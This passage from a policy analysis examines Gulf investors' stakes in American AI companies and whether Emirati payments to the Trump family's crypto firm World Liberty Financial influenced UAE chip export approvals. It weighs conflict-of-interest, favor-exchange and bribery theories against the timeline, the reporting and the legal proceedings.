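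The company will still need more money after its offering. Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand before the offering. The offering raises the amount on hand to about $250 billion, and revenue will have to cover much of the rest. But a listed company can sell shares to thousands of buyers, so a single fund that stays away has less power over it. OpenAI is more exposed to this pressure. It is still private, with a public offering expected next year, Parekh wrote in *AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that it had made $1.4 trillion in data center commitments.

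There is no publicly documented case of a Gulf investor changing a decision at Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. The closest test came in January 2026, when Amodei again publicly opposed training clusters in the Gulf. MGX co-led Anthropic's funding round the next month, so his criticism evidently did not prevent the investment. This is modest evidence against strong pressure from Gulf investors. But executives may drop a plan because they expect investors to object, and outsiders would never know.

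### Dependence on Gulf data centers

OpenAI also has the clearest exposure here, through Stargate UAE. The first 200 megawatts of the planned gigawatt were due in 2026, according to *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026). xAI agreed in November 2025 to develop a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia with Humain, which later became an xAI shareholder. Anthropic's announcement of its May funding round lists up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon, 5 from Google and Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's Colossus sites in the United States, but no Gulf site.

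MGX also owns data centers in the United States. It and partners including the investment firm BlackRock bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator valued at $40 billion. An owner can raise the rent or decline to renew a lease, which could hurt a customer short of compute. But American courts and police would protect the site, so owning American data centers gives Abu Dhabi much less power than hosting them at home.

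### The case for allied capital

Supporters of Gulf investment argue that it pays for American data centers and research, binds the Gulf to American technology and gives Washington something to trade for concessions.

The first claim is partly true. MGX was one of the initial equity partners in Stargate, the $500 billion project to build data centers for OpenAI in the United States. Alexander also lists a pledge of at least $20 billion for American data centers from Sajwani's company, Damac, and a plan by the Abu Dhabi fund ADQ to invest up to $12.5 billion in energy for them. But investment totals can overstate new construction. The purchase of Aligned mostly transferred an existing business to new owners, so the further $5 billion that MGX and its partners committed to expanding it is a better measure of what will be built. MGX said its May investment in Anthropic would support safety research,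 but that money went into a common pool, and nobody can trace it to particular projects.

The UAE's largest investment pledge is also its least certain. In March 2025 the White House announced that the country would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, on unclear terms, according to Adamson (2025) in *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy*. The pledge implies $700 billion over five years. Before the war with Iran, the International Monetary Fund forecast UAE budget surpluses of $158 billion over a similar period, according to Alexander. Surpluses alone could not pay for the pledge, though Abu Dhabi could make up the difference by selling other assets, borrowing or counting private investment. Gulf money also supplements American spending rather than replacing it. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, about 13 times the size of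 MGX's first fund.

There is less evidence that investment ties the Gulf to American technology. Abu Dhabi's Anthropic shares give it a reason to want the company to succeed, but it can own shares in Chinese companies too. Adamson points out that Lunate, the firm that reportedly took over G42's Chinese holdings, offered a fund invested in Alibaba and Xiaomi, and that 140 Emirati officials visited China in February 2025 to discuss investment. In 2024 Aramco's venture arm joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI company Zhipu, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform, which uses technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, also relied on cloud services from the Chinese company Tencent, according to the same article. Chips and cloud contracts probably create stronger ties than shares do, because they are harder to replace.

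Lawfare makes a more careful case for concessions. It proposes that Washington supply chips only if Gulf states limit their investments in Chinese AI and replace Chinese cloud services in sensitive areas. It would also steer Gulf money toward American data centers and projects that spread American technology in poorer countries. Washington's leverage in this plan comes from the chips, but Gulf states also gain leverage from their capital. Adamson warned in April 2025 that the UAE could use its $1.4 trillion pledge to seek looser chip rules, and BIS cited an Emirati investment promise when it relaxed those rules in July 2026.

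## The Trump family's crypto business and the chip approvals

Apart from the UAE's pledges to invest in American industry, Emirati money went to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that President Trump's family partly owns, while his administration was deciding how many chips the UAE could buy. The Trumps founded the company in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, a real estate developer who became Trump's Middle East envoy. Critics call the overlap corrupt, but they use the word for several different charges, which require different evidence.

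### Conflicts of interest, favors and bribes

An official has a conflict of interest when a private stake could sway their decision. Critics need to show only that the official has the stake and power over the decision, not that the stake changed the decision. Federal law bars most executive branch officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances, but it exempts the president.

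In an exchange of favors, one side gives a benefit because it expects something back or wants to repay what it has received. The parties may never state the terms. Messages or testimony could reveal the connection between the two benefits directly. Without them, critics have to infer it from timing and from decisions that make little sense on other grounds.

To convict an official of bribery, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the official corruptly sought or accepted something of value in return for being influenced in an official act. The payment can go to a relative, and a jury can infer the agreement from circumstances. But the official act must be a formal use of government power, such as granting an export license. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court held that merely arranging a meeting does not count. Presidents are even harder to prosecute because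 the Court gave them broad immunity for official acts in 2024.

### The sale of 49% of World Liberty

On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The president's son Eric signed the contract, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026). The public learned of the sale when the Wall Street Journal reported it at the end of January 2026.

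According to the Journal, the buyer was to pay half the price up front, which would send $187 million to Trump family entities. At least $31 million would go to entities tied to the Witkoffs. If both sums came from the first $250 million, the two families received about 87% of it, which left little for building the business. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* reports that Senator Warren later put the president's own gain from the deal at $263 million, citing his financial disclosure. That figure may be higher than the $187 million because it includes a share of the second payment.

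World Liberty confirmed to Fortune that the sale took place (Weiss, 2026, *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*). The two men who signed for the buyer also hold top positions at G42, which was then seeking American chips. When Fortune asked in May 2025 whether G42 had invested, Eric Trump declined to name the investors but called them "pretty meaningful".

The price valued World Liberty at just over $1 billion. At the time, its only product was a cryptocurrency that gave buyers a vote on some company decisions. An investor might reasonably have expected the company to prosper with its co-owner in the White House, but that meant betting partly on how much the presidency would benefit a private business. A law professor quoted in Semafor's *UAE royal took stake in Trump family firm, WSJ reports* (2026) called the sale a "five-alarm fire".

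World Liberty's spokesperson told Fortune that any link to the chip decisions was "100% false" and that private American companies should be free to raise capital. The White House said that Trump had no conflicts of interest because his assets were in a trust managed by his children. But Trump still profits from the assets in the trust, as the New York Times pointed out in April 2025. The sale therefore created a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected any decision about chips.

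### MGX's payment in USD1

MGX, by contrast, used World Liberty's digital token, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. MGX did not buy any part of World Liberty.

USD1 is a stablecoin, a token designed to always be worth one dollar. A customer pays a dollar for each token, and the issuer keeps that dollar in reserve so it can buy the token back later. Meanwhile, the issuer can invest the reserve in safe assets, such as short-term government debt, and keep the interest.

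MGX's payment gave World Liberty about $2 billion to invest. At 4% interest, that would earn $80 million a year, in line with the Times' estimate of tens of millions. MGX received its stake in Binance, and Binance received tokens it could redeem for dollars, so the $2 billion itself was not a gift to the Trumps. World Liberty benefited from the interest, which it would earn only as long as Binance or a later holder kept the tokens. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, was seeking a presidential pardon at the time, and Trump granted it in October 2025.

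MGX told the Times that it had compared several stablecoins on business suitability, the assets behind them and their compliance history. The claim about compliance history is hard to believe, because World Liberty had announced USD1 only about five weeks before it announced the deal. MGX also did not mention that a company backed by its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, already owned 49% of World Liberty. That stake would normally bring a share of the profits, so Tahnoon had a financial reason to favor USD1 even if he wanted nothing from Washington.

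### The payments and the chip decisions

| Date | World Liberty | Chip policy |
|---|---|---|
| January 16, 2025 | A Tahnoon-backed company agrees to buy 49% | |
| March 2025 | The company announces USD1 | Sheikh Tahnoon seeks chips in Washington and dines with Trump |
| Early May 2025 | The company announces MGX's use of USD1 | A new proposal raises the UAE's allowance from about 100,000 chips a year to 500,000 |
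| May 15, 2025 | | Trump visits Abu Dhabi to announce the chip agreement |
| November 19, 2025 | | The Commerce Department authorizes up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain |
| January 31, 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports the 49% sale | |
| July 10, 2026 | | BIS lifts the license requirement for G42 and promises MGX favorable review |

The two events closest in time are MGX's use of USD1 and the May 2025 agreement, which came about two weeks apart. The timing is suspicious but not conclusive, because Trump's tour of the Gulf gave both sides a deadline for finishing all kinds of business.

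The later dates fit less well with the idea that Sheikh Tahnoon simply bought the chip approvals. G42 waited ten months after the 49% sale for its first large authorization, and it had sought 100,000 chips a year, according to Just Security. The Commerce Department reportedly withheld approval until it had pressed the UAE on its investment pledges. But resistance inside the Commerce Department is weak evidence of what the White House wanted.

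### Who negotiated the deals

The New York Times published its main investigation on September 15, 2025, before the 49% sale was public. Its reporters interviewed more than 75 people and reviewed correspondence. They found people who were working on both deals but no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other, though this does not rule out a tacit understanding.

Steve Witkoff had the most serious conflict of interest. His son Zach was running World Liberty and announced the USD1 deal in Dubai. The Times reported that Steve Witkoff meanwhile argued for giving chips to the UAE and told senior officials it was vital to finish the agreement before Trump's trip. The Times also saw messages in which a G42 executive described an effort to get Witkoff's help with the Commerce Department. The White House denied that anyone had asked Witkoff for such help and said he received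 briefings on the chip talks but "did not participate" in them.

The wording matters because federal ethics rules restrict officials from participating in matters that could benefit their relatives. Receiving a briefing might comply with the rules, but urging colleagues to close the deal probably would not. The Times' account rests largely on unnamed officials, so settling the dispute would take testimony or internal records. Witkoff still had a financial interest in World Liberty in August 2025, three months after the company said he was fully divesting.

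The clearest link between the companies was Fiacc Larkin, G42's head of crypto, who became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser in January 2025. Larkin worked for both a company seeking chips and one that was making money for the president's family. The Times based its account of Larkin's roles on Larkin's LinkedIn profile and three people familiar with the matter. G42 did not address questions about Larkin, but said it had rigorous rules on conflicts of interest. Someone could have proposed a trade through Larkin, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

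The views of David Sacks, then Trump's AI and crypto adviser, are some evidence against the theory that the UAE had to pay for chip approvals. Sacks argued that chip sales to the Middle East should be practically unlimited, with safeguards, because Gulf money would otherwise finance Chinese AI. The Times did not report that Sacks had a stake in World Liberty that would explain this view.

Sacks did have conflicts of interest, however. An Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon now oversees had invested in Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks co-founded. Craft had also backed BitGo, the company chosen to hold USD1's reserves. Craft described the Emirati share as tiny. The White House gave Sacks an ethics waiver because his AI holdings were small, and said he had no financial interest in the chip deal.

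Opponents of the deal lost ground when Trump fired six National Security Council officials in early April 2025. One was David Feith, who wanted to restrict foreign access to the best chips for at least a year. The firings followed a meeting with the activist Laura Loomer, who said her objection to Feith had nothing to do with chips. The remaining skeptics wanted the UAE to cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies before any agreement. Sacks argued that such demands could sink the deal and that security terms could wait for later talks.

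The UAE also wanted TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, to build a factory in the Emirates. According to people who spoke to the Times, Witkoff and Sacks both came to support the factory, but the final deal did not include it.

### Did the UAE pay for the 2026 rule?

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who predicted a back door for China, said the only explanation for the July 2026 rule change was that "the UAE paid for it", according to Watson (2026), in *Why The Middle East Ai Arms Race Just Got A Green Light*. He argued that national security could not justify a rule that would put the world's largest data centers in the Gulf instead of the United States. This is an argument by elimination, so it fails if another motive could plausibly have produced the rule.

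The war with Iran, which began five months earlier, in February 2026, is such a motive, and it is one of the official reasons for the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security also lifted restrictions on support for the UAE's drone programs, which is consistent with rewarding a wartime partner. Watson notes that the UAE is the only member of its new country group outside the multilateral export control agreements, an exception that gratitude for wartime help could explain. But the war cannot explain the May 2025 chip agreement, which preceded it, and thanking the Emirati armed forces did not require a promise to MGX.

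Commercial policy explains more of the rule. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bureau's reasons included close commercial ties and the UAE's commitment to effective export controls. Freifeld reported that the bureau also called the UAE the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and valued its direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. The rule helps eight American technology companies as well as G42. An administration that shared Sacks's view of chip exports could have adopted most of the rule without any payment.

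The administration has also loosened chip exports to countries that have no known stake in World Liberty. On the day it authorized chips for G42, it authorized the same number for Saudi Arabia's Humain, and it later agreed to a larger total for Qatar. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. The China decision is better evidence of a general change in policy than the Saudi and Qatari cases, because the Trump family's company has licensed its name to property developments in both Gulf countries and Qatar gave the US government a jet for Trump's use.

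These explanations account less well for the special treatment of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies. Any policy of supplying the UAE with chips would probably involve G42, as Biden's did, but the promise to MGX looks more like a favor to a particular company. CNBC notes, in a report republished as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, that nothing in the rule shows the crypto dealings influenced it. That is true, but officials would be very unlikely to state such a motive in a regulation.

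McGuire's claim is therefore too strong. Just Security argues more cautiously that officials probably wanted to revive stalled investments and reward an ally, and that the family's financial ties "may also have helped". On this view, the payments could have affected a decision that already had other supporters. To test this, investigators would need the drafts of the rule, a record of who added the sentence about MGX, and officials' communications with World Liberty and Sheikh Tahnoon's staff.

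### Congress, the lawsuit and Trump's answer

Warren and other Senate Democrats sent letters about the Emirati dealings in June, July and August 2026. On July 10 they called for hearings into whether the UAE-linked investments had influenced decisions on chips, arms sales and other policies. Warren also wanted Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to testify about the rule.

Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so Democrats could not call hearings or issue subpoenas on their own. In 2025 Democrats had tried and failed to amend a stablecoin bill to bar the Trump family from issuing a coin. Watson describes bipartisan support for two bills to tighten control of chip exports, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, but these address chip security and not the payments.

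A shareholder of Circle, whose stablecoin competes with USD1, has filed a lawsuit accusing Trump and World Liberty of profiting illegally from more than $2 billion in UAE-linked deals (Henderson, 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*). World Liberty replied that it follows all American laws.

The suit relies on the Constitution's foreign emoluments clause, which bars federal officeholders from accepting a present or emolument "of any kind whatever, from any King, Prince, or foreign State" without the consent of Congress. An emolument is a profit or payment, though lawyers disagree about whether the term covers ordinary business at market prices. The clause does not require proof of a favor in return, so the plaintiff could win without showing that the money influenced chip policy.

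The plaintiff still faces several obstacles. Eric Trump signed the 49% sale before his father became president, although any payments after the inauguration would fall within Trump's time in office. World Liberty could also argue that Sheikh Tahnoon's company was a private buyer. That would be harder to argue for MGX, which the Emirati state backs. The plaintiff must also show that they were personally harmed, and any harm to a shareholder in a competing company is less direct than harm to the company itself. In 2021, the Supreme Court ended two emoluments suits from Trump's first term because he had left office, without deciding what the clause prohibits.

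On November 8, 2026, Ross Douthat of CBS asked Trump on *60 Minutes* how World Liberty's Emirati investors differed from a similar arrangement involving the Biden family. Trump confirmed that he co-owned the company but said, "I know nothing about it", according to Raw Story's *Trump cornered on '60 Minutes' over family business interests* (2026). Asked why he had not divested, Trump replied, "How do you divest from cash?"

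If Trump did not know about the sale, that would weaken the claim that it swayed his decisions in 2025. But it is a poor defense of the July 2026 rule, because the White House had been answering press questions about the sale since February. The reply about cash also missed the point, since Trump could sell an ownership stake in a company.

Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in that month's midterm elections (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). When the new Congress sits in January 2027, Democrats will be able to schedule the hearings they requested in July and issue subpoenas without Republican votes. As its senior Democrat, Warren is in line to lead the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. The committee could demand the Commerce Department's records on the MGX sentence and World Liberty's payment records, though the White House could resist by claiming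 executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal advice confidential.
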